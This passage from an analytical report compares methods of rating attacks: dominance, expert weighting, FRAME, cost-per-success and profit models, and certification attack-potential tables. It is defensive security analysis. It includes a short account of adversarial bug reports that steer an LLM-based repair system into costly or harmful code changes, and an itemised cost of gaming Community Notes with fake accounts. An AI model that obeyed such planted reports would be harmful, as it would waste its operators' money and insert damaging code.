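With this many factors, most pairs may stay unranked. If two attacks differed at random on all five factors and the success rate, one would dominate the other only if it were better on all six. That happens in 2 of the 64 (2⁶) possible outcomes, or about 3%. In practice, an attack that needs more expertise often also needs more time, so dominance should rank more than 3% of pairs.

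The bank can rank the mask attack below the replayed video, but it shouldn't ignore the mask attack. Once the app blocks replayed videos, no other attack in the table dominates the mask attack.

*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) applies dominance to attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps that lead to an attacker's goal. It compares attacks only on cost and damage. In its example, an attack that costs 1 and does 200 units of damage dominates one that costs 4 and does the same damage. The attacks that no other attack dominates make up the Pareto front. Each is the most damaging attack available to someone who can't spend more than it costs, so a defender with a rough idea of the attackers' budget can use the front to find the worst case.

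Defenders can compare their own options in a similar way. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) looks for the attacker's cheapest response to each set of defences. In one example, two attacks are still possible when both defences are active. They cost 15 and 20, so the attacker would choose the one that costs 15. A set of defences isn't worth buying if another set costs less and forces the attacker to spend more.

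### Weights from expert judgement

A weighted score can rank any two attacks, but someone has to choose the weights. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) derives them from the judgments of eight experts in security and adversarial machine learning. It uses the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare two items at a time. For example, the experts judged whether data similar to the training data or control of a sensor is harder for an attacker to obtain, and by how much.

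Comparing every pair of attributes would take too long. Twenty attributes make 190 pairs, but sorting them into four groups of five reduces this to 46 comparisons, with ten inside each group and six between the groups. The main groups in the study were attacker access and knowledge, attack impact, attack complexity, and attack performance.

The answers determine the weights. Suppose an expert thinks a model is three times as hard to obtain as its training data, and the training data twice as hard as an ordinary user account. The model should then be six times as hard to obtain as the account, so the weights are 6, 2 and 1, or 67%, 22% and 11%. If the expert instead says the model is only twice as hard to obtain as the account, the answers are inconsistent. Bitton and colleagues checked for this and asked experts to revise answers that were too inconsistent. They then averaged the weights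 and gave each attack a severity score, which falls as the attack requires more of the attacker and rises with its impact.

| Attack | Severity |
|---|---|
| Model extraction through queries | 8.0 |
| Black-box evasion, attacker sees only decisions | 7.9 |
| Black-box test of whether a record was in the training data | 7.7 |
| Black-box evasion, attacker sees the model's scores | 7.6 |
| White-box evasion | 6.9 |
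| Black-box poisoning | 6.3 or 6.8 |
| White-box poisoning | 5.6 |

Poisoning scores low because the attacker needs write access to the training data. The experts gave their answers before Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could control part of a large image dataset for $60 a year. Experts surveyed now might rate poisoning as more severe, at least for models trained on data from the open web.

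The published weights for access and knowledge add up to about 50%, those for complexity to 24% and those for impact to 17%. If all the weights add up to 100%, only about 9% is left for performance, which includes the success rate. On a ten-point scale, an attack that always works would then score less than one point higher than an otherwise identical attack that almost never works. This weighting may be reasonable for a general warning about a class of attacks, but it is a poor way to choose between two attacks whose success rates the bank has measured.

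The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Bitton and colleagues consider strong, but agreement doesn't show that the experts' opinions match what attackers do. The results are also inconsistent, because the text lists evasion using a substitute model trained on similar data among the most severe attacks, while the table gives it only 7.1.

### FRAME: a score for one system

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, calculate scores for a particular system and a particular kind of attacker, such as an employee or a customer. The calculation has four steps:

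1. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about what this attacker could see or change, and how much each kind of harm would matter. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 1.
2. For each attack, the software multiplies the numbers for all the conditions the attack needs. It then takes the logarithm and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
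3. It estimates the attack's success rate from published experiments on similar systems. If there is no exact match, it uses less similar experiments and gives them less weight.
4. It multiplies feasibility by success rate to get the likelihood, then multiplies the likelihood by impact and by 10.

If an attack has both a digital and a physical version, the combined likelihood is

L = 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical)

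Suppose the digital version has a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 90%, and the physical version has a feasibility of 0.5 and a success rate of 40%. Multiplying feasibility by success rate gives likelihoods of 0.72 and 0.20, so the combined likelihood is 1 − 0.28 × 0.80 = 0.776. With an impact of 0.8, the attack scores 6.2 out of 10.

Because the method multiplies, a missing condition can rule out an attack that would still score points in a weighted sum. Special rules cover cases that multiplication misses. For example, white-box attacks score zero if the attacker can see only the system's decisions.

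The rescaling makes scores from different systems hard to compare, because the most feasible attack gets 1 even on a system where every attack is difficult. The method also adds a small constant before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm, and the choice of constant affects the scores. If three attacks have raw feasibilities of 1, 0.1 and 0, the middle one scores about 0.67 with a constant of 0.001, but about 0.83 with one millionth.

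The impact formula also seems to contain a mistake. As printed, it multiplies together the values of (1 − severity) for each kind of harm, so worse harm would give a lower score. The text describes the opposite, so the formula should probably subtract this product from 1. For two harms with severities of 0.5 and 0.6, the printed formula gives 0.2 and the corrected one gives 0.8.

#### Results and validation

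Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems in real use, including an email malware classifier and a model that ranks product reviews on a shopping site. For the review model, the attacker was someone posing as a buyer. Evasion attacks that push dishonest reviews up the list got the two highest scores, 5.98 and 5.59. Two attacks that slow the system down scored 2.85 and 2.74, and model extraction scored 2.68.

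Extraction therefore came last of the five, although Bitton and colleagues rank it as the most severe. Their ranking measures general severity, which is higher for extraction because it needs little access, while the shop's ranking reflects its owners' main concern, the credibility of their reviews.

The people who worked on each system largely agreed with FRAME's ranking of the attacks on it. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning rated the rankings' accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average, but they had already seen FRAME's output, which may have influenced them. The test would have been stronger if the specialists had ranked the attacks first and their list had then been compared with FRAME's.

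The success rates are another weak point. A language model extracted them from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. More than half of the papers were about computer vision. The specialists also pointed out that the questionnaire has no question about the number of queries, even though monitoring could make an attack with many queries less feasible.

FRAME can also recalculate a score after the owner adds a defence. For the review model, it assumed that adversarial training would reduce evasion's success rate to 30%, and multiplied the old scores by 0.3. The scores of the two evasion attacks fell to 1.80 and 1.68, below those of the other three attacks. But the old scores already included a success rate. If that rate was 80%, the correct multiplier would be 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so multiplying by 0.3 makes the defence look more effective than it is.

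### Cost per success

Money gives attacks of different classes a common unit. As with effort, the expected cost of a first success is the preparation cost F plus m/p, where m is the cost per attempt and p is the success rate. N successes therefore cost an average of

F + Nm/p

A cheap attack might cost nothing to prepare and $2 per attempt, and succeed 5% of the time, so each success costs $2/0.05 = $40 on average. A sophisticated attack might cost $20,000 to prepare and $1 per attempt, and succeed half the time, so each success costs an average of $1/0.5 = $2 on top of the preparation.

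| Successes | Cheap attack | Sophisticated attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $20,002 |
| 100 | $4,000 | $20,200 |
| 526 | $21,040 | $21,052 |
| 1,000 | $40,000 | $22,000 |
| 10,000 | $400,000 | $40,000 |

The sophisticated attack saves $38 per success, so it recovers its $20,000 preparation cost, F, after about 526 successes. Someone who wants a few accounts spends less with the cheap attack, while a gang that wants thousands spends less with the sophisticated one. If somebody publishes the sophisticated tool, F falls to almost nothing and the sophisticated attack is the better choice from the start.

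A better detector can make fraud more expensive but also give attackers a stronger reason to invest in the sophisticated attack. If the bank halves the cheap attack's success rate, each success with it costs $80 and the break-even point falls to about 256.

#### When attempts are limited

If the app allows five tries per account, the cheap attack has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵), and the sophisticated one has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵). An attacker who wants one particular customer's account may therefore pay for the sophisticated attack, however much it costs.

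An attacker who doesn't care whose account he gets can move on to another victim. Suppose he has to spend $30 on stolen identity documents for each victim. The cheap attack needs about 4.4 victims per success, which adds $133 and brings the total to about $173 per success. The sophisticated attack needs just over one, which adds $31 and brings the total to about $33. The break-even point falls from 526 to 143.

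#### Assumptions

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that the attacker doesn't learn from failures, and that the defender doesn't block the attack. Each assumption can change the ranking:

- If the cheap attack always works on one customer in 20 and never on the rest, the chance of success within five tries is 5%, not 23%.
- If the attacker learns from failures, his success rate rises over time and the formula overstates his costs.
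- If the bank recognises and blocks the sophisticated tool after 200 successes, each success will have cost $20,000/200 + $2 = $102. The cheap attack would have been the better choice at $40.

Konstantin Berlin predicted that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours, which is in effect a claim about the third assumption. If he is right, attackers have little time to recover the cost of an expensive tool.

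### What it costs to manipulate a fact-check

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) itemises the cost of an attack on Community Notes, a system on the social network X. Users write notes that correct misleading posts, and other users vote on whether the notes are helpful. The system shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other support it. An attacker can imitate this agreement with accounts whose voting records suggest different political views.

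The cost of getting one note published is

C = c_m + n_v × n_a × c_a + n_v × c_v

where

- c_m is the one-time cost of a model that predicts how the system will treat a note, which is close to $0;
- n_v is the number of votes needed, here 10;
- n_a is the number of accounts needed per vote, here 1;
- c_a is the cost of an account, about $3 a month for a phone number;
- c_v is the cost of casting a vote, about 5 cents for ten seconds' work at California's minimum wage.

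The total is $30.50 ($0 + $30 + $0.50), and the accounts make up 98% of it. The estimate applies to notes that ten votes can push over the threshold. Of notes with below-median scores, 7% to 10.7% needed fewer than ten extra votes, depending on how extreme the attacker's accounts could appear.

The $30.50 is probably too low. It pays for one month of phone service, but accounts must be at least six months old before they can vote. If the attacker has to keep the phone numbers for all six months, the accounts cost $180. The formula also leaves out the votes that build up each account's record. In the simulation, each account cast 100 of these, so ten accounts would cast 1,000, at a cost of $50 unless the attacker automated the work. The total would then be about $230.

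But the attacker could reuse the accounts, in which case all but 50 cents of the $230 is preparation. If the accounts survived long enough to promote 100 notes, the average cost would be ($230 + 100 × $0.50)/100, or $2.80 per note. But X looks for groups of accounts that vote together, and these groups become easier to spot with each use. Selvam and colleagues left these safeguards out of their formula and didn't test the attack on the live site, so actual costs may be higher.

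The cost breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows which defences would matter. Making voters solve a puzzle would raise only a 50-cent part of the cost and would annoy honest users. If a random 1% of users decided the outcome, an attacker would need about 100 accounts for each vote that counts, which would raise the cost from about $30 to $3,000. X has introduced a form of this defence, which recalculates each note's score using only the votes X requested from contributors and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. The hundredfold increase was calculated for a 1% sample and does not measure the effect of X's rule. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes for its owner, xAI.

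### Attacker cost against defender cost

Some attacks are a problem mainly because they cost the defender more than the attacker. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) studied automated program repair, in which a language model reads a bug report and changes the software to fix the bug. An attacker can submit a false report to waste the defender's money or to get a harmful change made.

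| Item | Average cost per report |
|---|---|
| Writing a malicious report | $0.0003 |
| Screening a report with the best filter | $0.0027 |
| Running the repair system | $0.87 |

For $1, an attacker could produce about 3,400 reports, which would cost the defender almost $3,000 to process. This imbalance is serious if the attacker wants to cause expense, but it matters less if he wants to insert one harmful change, because he may need only a few reports.

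Przymus and colleagues point out that even the filter costs about nine times as much as the attack, but it can still save the defender money. The best filter caught 47% of the malicious reports, so each malicious report it screens saves an average of 0.47 × $0.87, or about 41 cents, in repair costs. At $0.0027 per report, the filter pays for itself if more than about one report in 150 is malicious. This estimate leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting honest reports and the benefit of preventing harmful changes.

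The attacker's figure covers only the charge for running a language model. It leaves out the work of designing the attack and the cost of accounts for submitting the reports. If each report needed a new $3 account, like those in the Community Notes estimate, the attacker's cost would rise about ten thousandfold. The defender might therefore gain more from limiting reports per account than from a cheaper filter. The study tested only one repair system, so the $0.87 figure may not apply to others.

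### Would the attack make a profit?

A cheap attack may still not be worth making. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) defines an attack's utility as the attacker's gain minus the cost. If each success earns g, the attack is profitable when g > F/N + m/p. The table applies this test to the $40 attack and the $20,000 attack.

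| Gain per success | Successes | Profit from cheap attack | Profit from sophisticated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 300 | −$3,000 | −$11,600 |
| $30 | 1,000 | −$10,000 | $8,000 |
| $100 | 300 | $18,000 | $9,400 |
| $100 | 1,000 | $60,000 | $78,000 |

At $30 per account, the cheap attack always loses money, while the sophisticated one becomes profitable after about 714 successes. A bank that ranked attacks by the cost of the first success would put the cheap one first, even though an attacker seeking profit has no reason to use it.

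Gains also vary between targets. Someone applying fraudulently for a loan might spend much more to get $50,000 than to get $1,000. Kireev and colleagues found that defences treating all cases as equally important can be weaker against attackers who concentrate on the valuable ones.

#### The case against robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies don't need robust models, which resist adversarial attacks. Robust models can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train and are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

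Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, a the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − a)(1 − A) + a, which simplifies to 1 − A + aA, and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better when

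z < aA

If the original model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, staying above 94.05%. The company's cost of training the robust model raises that threshold.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If an error on an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the limit becomes

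z < akA/(1 − a + ak)

With k = 10, the company could accept a loss of up to 8.7 percentage points. Raff and colleagues recognise that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it.

They recommend changing the system around the model before making the model itself robust. Several of their suggestions make attacks less profitable. Requiring a credit card to sign up raises the cost of each new account. Retraining the model every few months can stop a prepared attack from working, so the attacker has to spread the cost of preparing it over fewer successes. Random checks of the model's decisions help the company estimate how common attacks are. Against poisoning, they suggest digital signatures that reveal whether anyone has altered the training data or its labels.

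Raff and colleagues give the example of a fraud against a Chinese government tax office, in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass facial recognition and obtained $77 million. They argue that in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have been a better defence. That seems right for a tax office, but a bank that wants to let customers open accounts from home can't require them to visit a branch. The size of the fraud also shows that a $20,000 preparation cost would do little to deter someone with a valuable target.

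#### A reply

Attackers will attack a company's model more often if it is easy to fool and they find out that fooling it is profitable. If attacks rose from 1% to 10% of inputs, the acceptable loss of accuracy would rise from 0.95 to 9.5 percentage points, even with equal costs. Today's attack rate therefore may not predict whether the company will need a robust model next year.

Raff and colleagues accept part of this reply. They expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, an attack on the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They recommend robust models for some organisations with valuable or widely used systems, including banks, governments and companies whose models many customers build on. They also think robust methods are the best remedy when attackers can study the product itself, as with antivirus software that anyone can install.

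A robust model may only need to resist input changes that are profitable for the attacker. Kireev and colleagues propose a training method aimed at attackers who weigh costs against gains. A model trained this way might lose less accuracy than one trained to resist every small change, which would weaken the economic argument against robust models.

### Choosing a ranking

Dominance helps testers decide what to test first. If the replayed video and the mask take the same route into the app, testers can start with the video and try the mask only if the video fails. A bank can make this comparison early because it needs only rough levels for each factor, not exact prices.

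Expert weights and FRAME suit a company that has a long list of possible attacks and few measurements of its own. The company can use them to decide which classes to investigate, but a difference of a few tenths of a point doesn't justify repairing one weakness before another. Once the company has tested the attacks, it should rely on its own success rates instead of averages from the literature. For certification, evaluators need the official points table, because a pass has to mean the same thing for every product.

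To predict which attack criminals will use in bulk, the bank should compare costs per success at several values of N. To decide whether a defence will discourage them, it should use the profit test. An attacker with a political motive may accept a loss, so the bank should ask what that attacker can afford rather than what they would earn.

The attacker's profit is a poor guide to the bank's losses. A fraudster might earn $100 from an account while the bank loses $2,000 in refunds and investigation. If a defence raised his cost per success from $40 to $90, he would still profit by $10, and the bank could still lose $2,000 each time.

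## How stable is a rating between evaluators and over time?

Suppose an expert needs more than six months to find an attack using only public information and standard equipment, but a layperson with the instructions can then repeat it in under an hour. In the general Common Criteria table, this attack scores 25 points, which is beyond High, so a product vulnerable to it can still pass at every level. In the ISO/IEC draft for injection attacks, it scores 15, which is Basic, so the product fails at every level. In the smartcard table, it scores 14, which is too low for any rating.

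| Factor | General table | Injection draft | Smartcard table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find the attack | 19 | 10 | 6 |
| Expertise to find it | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard equipment | 0 | 0 | 1 to find, 2 to repeat |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 14 |
| Result | can pass at every level | fails at every level | fails at every level |

The three evaluators agree on every fact about the attack, but their tables assign different points for time. In the general table, a long search can earn 19 of the 57 possible points. The other two tables give it at most 10 and 6 points, respectively, and reserve up to 10 more for slow repetition, which this attack doesn't need. Their low scores seem more realistic once the instructions are on the internet. Until then, the general table describes the danger better, because only someone willing to spend six months can carry out the attack.

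The FIDO Alliance's scheme would put the attack in Level C because of the time and expertise it requires, and the scheme's laboratories wouldn't test for it. A statement such as "resists attackers of High potential" therefore means little unless the certificate names the rating table used.

### Can evaluators add up levels?

The levels of each factor are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. An expert is more skilled than a proficient attacker, but nobody has measured by how much. Adding points treats these distances as if they had been measured. In the general table, the steps from layman to proficient and from proficient to expert each add 3 points, as does a second month of work, so all three count as equal.

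Different assumptions can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose a layman finds one attack in two months and an expert finds another in just under a week. The table gives the points for the time and expertise used to find each attack.

| Scoring table | Layman, two months | Expert, one week | Harder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 7 | 7 | equal |
| Smartcard | 5 | 7 | the expert's |
| Injection draft | 10 | 8 | the layman's |

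Certifiers can reply that they never meant the points as measurements. Laboratories, developers and certification bodies set the values together so that the totals fit attacks they have already seen. ENISA says its smartcard method draws on experience from evaluations and on advice from the smartcard industry, given through joint expert groups. A different group advised on ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which covers products such as truck tachographs.

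Evaluators who have discussed many of the same cases will probably give similar scores to familiar attacks on familiar products. But their agreement doesn't show that the total score matches the effort a real attacker would need, and their experience may not carry over to a new kind of product.

Some attacks can be compared without points. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, test whether one attack dominates another by comparing their levels directly, and require the dominant attack to do at least as much damage. The result holds for any table in which a higher level never lowers the score. The test can't rank the layman's attack against the expert's, because one needs more time and the other more skill.

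### Smartcard points outside smartcards

GlobalPlatform, an industry association that sets standards for secure chips and devices, rates attacks with the smartcard table. The chair of its attack expert group is unhappy with how well the table fits. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, explains that people use the table for products it was never meant for because there are few other accepted methods.

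His main example is the trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a phone's processor that handles secrets such as payment keys. It differs from a smartcard in several ways that affect the score:

- Many smartcards share a key, so losing one key can compromise a whole class of cards. A phone usually has its own key, and the disaster would be an attack that spreads easily to other phones.
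- The smartcard table gives points for the number of cards an attacker uses up, mostly in physical attacks that destroy them. A remote attack on a phone destroys nothing and gets no points here.
- Manufacturers regularly patch connected devices, but often can't update a smartcard. The table has no factor for the chance that a patch will stop the attack.

O'Donoghue also objects that the method hardly considers attacks with several parts. He describes a published attack on Qualcomm's trusted execution environment that needed four separate vulnerabilities. Each took one expert up to a week or a month with standard equipment, and he scores each at only 6 to 8 points for identification. (ENISA's 2025 points would give 8 or 9.)

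Scoring the four vulnerabilities together raises the total only slightly. If each took a month, the whole attack took about four months and scores 5 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment. That total of 11 is only 2 points more than the score for a single vulnerability that took a month. If a proficient attacker could then repeat the attack within an hour, exploitation would add 4 points, bringing the total to 15, still one point short of the lowest rating.

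The score looks too low for such an uncommon attack. According to O'Donoghue, successful remote attacks on these environments are rare, almost all of them combine several vulnerabilities, and most vulnerabilities are useless to an attacker. The general manual counts time only from the first suspicion of the weakness that works, so it leaves out months spent on the useless ones. However, a low score is fair if full instructions for the attack are public and the phone has no patch.

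GlobalPlatform's group is working on a rating method for software. One idea is to split expertise into general skill in analysing software and experience with the particular type of product. The criticism of capping the points for time matters for biometric systems too, because the injection draft, which adapts the smartcard method, also caps them.

### How one attack on a car gets every rating

Carmakers use a similar table from the standard ISO/SAE 21434. It turns the total into a feasibility rating, where "high" means easy for the attacker. A total of 0 to 13 points is high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Breier and Hou scored four attacks on car electronics that had no special protection, changing only who the attacker was and whether someone had already published the method.

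| Attack | First attacker, own unit | Follower, own unit | Follower in a workshop | Follower with brief access to a victim's car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open debugging port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
| Disturbing the voltage to get past an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Working out a key from power consumption | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
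| Disturbing a software check with an electromagnetic pulse | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

The electromagnetic attack gets all four ratings even though the car part stays the same. The first attacker needs months to find the right position and timing, which scores 17 points, while a follower who has read the method needs up to a week, which scores 1. Knowing the method lowers the total by 16 points, and differences in access change it by up to 10. If the damage would be major, the car's risk value ranges from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale.

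The table makes this worse because it has no steps between one month (4 points) and six months (17). An attack that takes five weeks instead of four scores 13 points more, enough to move its rating from medium to very low. The general Common Criteria table would add only 3 points.

ISO/SAE 21434 also offers two simpler methods, and these are perfectly stable for physical attacks, but only because they ignore the product. One gives every attack that needs physical access the rating "very low". The other borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades the severity of software flaws. It multiplies four values and a constant:

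E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

Here V depends on how the attacker reaches the system, C on the complexity of the attack, P on the privileges the attacker needs, and U on whether a user must take part. For physical access, V is 0.2, so E can't exceed 0.91. Any value up to 1.05 counts as very low, so every attack that needs physical access gets that rating. Reading a key shared by a whole fleet through an open port is therefore rated the same as extracting a key from a well-tested secure chip.

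Breier and Hou chose the levels themselves, using published attacks as a guide, so their table shows how much the assumptions matter but doesn't measure how much real teams disagree. They also cite car-industry work by Greiner and colleagues, who found the ratings inconsistent and reported that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently.

Their remedy is to fix the assumptions in advance. Analysts should normally score the attack for someone who already knows the method, assume the widest access that any relevant attacker has, and give the product no credit for resistance that nobody has documented or tested. Two teams that follow these rules should reach more similar scores. The rules are deliberately cautious, so an attack that would take its inventor 27 points of effort may be scored at 11 even before anyone has published it.

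### How often do raters agree?

Researchers seem not to have measured directly how well laboratories agree on attack potential. The closest evidence comes from other security scales.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were within one level of each other in 29 (96.7%). Cohen's kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how much credit was given for scores that were close but not identical. On this measure, 0 means raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Most disagreements arose where documents described a control but the assessors had nothing they could inspect.

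The paper concludes that differences of one level are unlikely to change its final results much, but they could in an attack-potential table. One level can be worth up to 6 points, when access changes from moderate to difficult, and the Enhanced-Basic band is only 4 points wide. Suppose two evaluators disagree only about access and score an attack at 12 and 18. A product at AVA_VAN.3 fails with the first score and passes with the second. If evaluators agreed on each of the five factors 60% of the time, independently, they would agree on all five in only about 8% of cases (0.6⁵).

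Agreement looks better when researchers compare final severity bands. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system that lets AI agents make payments, eight people rated the same threats after practising on two examples. They filled in 21 items per threat, from which the researchers calculated a severity band. The band matched an earlier rater's in 111 of 120 ratings, or 92.5%.

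Pairs of raters agreed on the band in about 92% of comparisons, though they may have scored the items beneath it differently. This figure is not corrected for chance, and if most of the threats belong in the same band, even careless raters will often agree. The raters also worked from a list of threats, whereas an evaluator has to find the attacks first. The Common Criteria manual acknowledges that evaluators find some weaknesses only because they happen to recognise them, and describes this method as "not reproducible in approach". Two laboratories could give every attack the same score and still disagree about a product because only one of them thought of the easiest attack.

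Ordinary vulnerability scores give a larger sample. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) compares the CVSS values that companies choose for their own reports with those its analysts choose. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Nozomi Networks Inc* (2023) shows agreement on 189 of 240 values, or 78.8%. Each vulnerability has eight values, so if the disagreements were independent, all eight would match about 15% of the time.

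Some of these differences come from missing information. In a comparison with another company's ratings, NVD analysts rated an attack's complexity as low because the public description mentioned no obstacles that would make it high, though the company might have known of one. Attack-potential evaluators have the same problem when they rely on public sources, although at higher levels they can study the design.

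*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users, 59 of whom later rated the same vulnerabilities again. It links inconsistency more to features of the scoring system, such as unclear metrics, than to users' work experience or knowledge of the documentation. Clearer definitions might therefore help more than more experienced or better-trained raters. But a CVSS assessment takes about five minutes on average, far less than a laboratory spends on an attack, so laboratories may well be more consistent.

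### Deriving ratings from published scores

A formula would remove some of the judgement from the rating. In 2026 three staff members of Italy's cybersecurity agency proposed one that converts a published CVSS score into an attack-potential band. They did so because EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, requires developers to assess each vulnerability that might affect a certified product, and more than 40,000 new vulnerabilities appeared in 2024.

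Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, start from the same exploitability value, E, that the car standard uses. It runs from about 0.12, for the hardest attacks, to 3.89, for the easiest. They draw a straight line that gives 24 points at the hard end and 0 at the easy end:

attack potential = 24.77 − 6.37 × E

A simple attack over the internet that needs no privileges or help from a user has an E of 3.89 and scores 0, which is Basic. If the attack is complex, E falls to about 2.22 and the score rises to 10.6, which is Enhanced-Basic.

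They tested the line on 20 vulnerabilities found by their agency's laboratory. The predicted band was right for 12 (60%), too low for four and too high for four. Guessing among four equally common bands would be right about 25% of the time, so the line has some predictive value. With only 20 cases, though, its true accuracy could be from about 36% to 81%. A line fitted to the data also got 12 right but could never predict High.

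Malacario and colleagues regard overestimates as the less serious mistake, because the evaluator merely checks a vulnerability that turns out to be residual. This seems backwards. If the formula overestimates the effort, it can classify an easy attack as residual, and nobody will check that attack, whereas an underestimate only causes extra work.

The formula also inherits the car standard's problem with physical attacks. The E of a physical attack never exceeds 0.91, so all physical attacks score about 19 or more. Breier and Hou give the open debugging port 3 points for a follower with his own unit, which makes it one of the easiest attacks on their list, but the formula would rate it as Moderate.

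Malacario and colleagues used only vulnerabilities discovered by a single evaluator, since different evaluators might interpret the factors differently. This was sensible for a first test, but the formula could not reflect disagreement between evaluators. They recommend a user guide to make evaluators' judgements more consistent.

E also doesn't change when someone publishes a working attack, even if it is an easy tool to use. CVSS has a separate value for this, called exploit code maturity. Malacario and colleagues explain how it should affect time, expertise and knowledge, but they leave it out of the final formula.

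### When expert work becomes easy

Ratings usually fall over time. For example, the FIDO Alliance added cheap deepfakes to its two lower levels in 2023. ISO/IEC notes in its draft on injection attacks that an attack's level "can vary through time".

How far a rating falls depends on the table. If someone turns the expert's six-month attack into an app that a layperson can find and use within an hour, the score drops from 25 to 0 in the general table, from 15 to 0 in the injection draft, and from 14 to 3 in the smartcard table. Under the general table, a product that could pass at the highest level now fails at the lowest, while under the other two it had already failed before the app existed. Tables that score exploitation separately are less sensitive to publication because they are designed on the assumption that the inventor will share the method.

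AI agents can have the same effect without anyone publishing an attack. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites a Mozilla report on using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. Mozilla counted 423 security fixes in Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's April announcement that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities on its own.

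Finding flaws with AI can also be cheap. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, reports that in the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems identified 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted. They also found 18 real flaws in 54 million lines of code, at about $152 per task. In March 2026 an open-source agent broke into three consumer robots, a task that had previously required deep expertise. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops such agents, so he has a commercial interest.

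He also cites figures on the time between a vulnerability becoming public and an exploit appearing. Across 3,549 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits, the median fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 by 2021, about five by 2023 and zero in 2025. AI agents can't explain most of this, because the largest fall came before ChatGPT existed. The figures also measure calendar days rather than hours of work, and leave out vulnerabilities that nobody exploited. They do show that a rating can now be out of date for less time before someone notices.

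#### From AI results to points

Suppose an attack on the bank's app used to take an expert a month with public information and standard equipment. In the general table, the attack scores 4 for time and 6 for expertise, and the total of 10 is rated Enhanced-Basic. If a proficient attacker with an AI agent can do the same in a day, the attack scores 3 and the app fails at every level. An agent that can work out the app's design from the software alone might also remove the need for the developer's documents, which would lower the score further.

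The evaluator also has to decide whether the agent counts as equipment. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The general table treats equipment with restricted sale as bespoke, so an attack that needs such a model might get 7 extra points. On the day a similar model went on general sale, the attack on the bank would fall from 10 points to 3, although neither the app nor the attack had changed.

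So far, this evidence concerns flaws in ordinary software. It applies fairly directly to an injection method, such as a way to replace the images from a phone's camera. It is much less relevant to the injection instrument, because an agent that is good at finding software flaws may not be good at making a fake face that a liveness check accepts. The evidence therefore doesn't support lowering every score by the same amount to allow for AI.

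Scores don't have to fall, because developers can use the same agents to find and fix weaknesses first. Each of Mozilla's fixes may have removed an easy attack, leaving outsiders with harder ones. The risk of a lower score is greatest for products whose developers don't search for weaknesses or whose customers don't install the updates.

### Re-rating and certificate lifetimes

Common Criteria certificates are typically valid for five years, according to Malacario and colleagues. Certifiers have several ways to keep a rating current during that time, but most depend on somebody noticing a change.

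The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security asks evaluators to repeat their search of public vulnerability databases before the certificate is issued if they did the search 30 days or more before the final report. Smartcard evaluators stop counting the development time of older techniques after a set date.

Under EUCC's assurance continuity process, when a new vulnerability might affect a certified product, the developer has to find out whether it applies, whether attackers could exploit it, and whether its attack potential makes it residual. Malacario and colleagues describe this as slow and expensive. The certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration, and any change, including a security patch, formally affects it. A developer who fixes a weakness quickly may therefore have to pay for another review.

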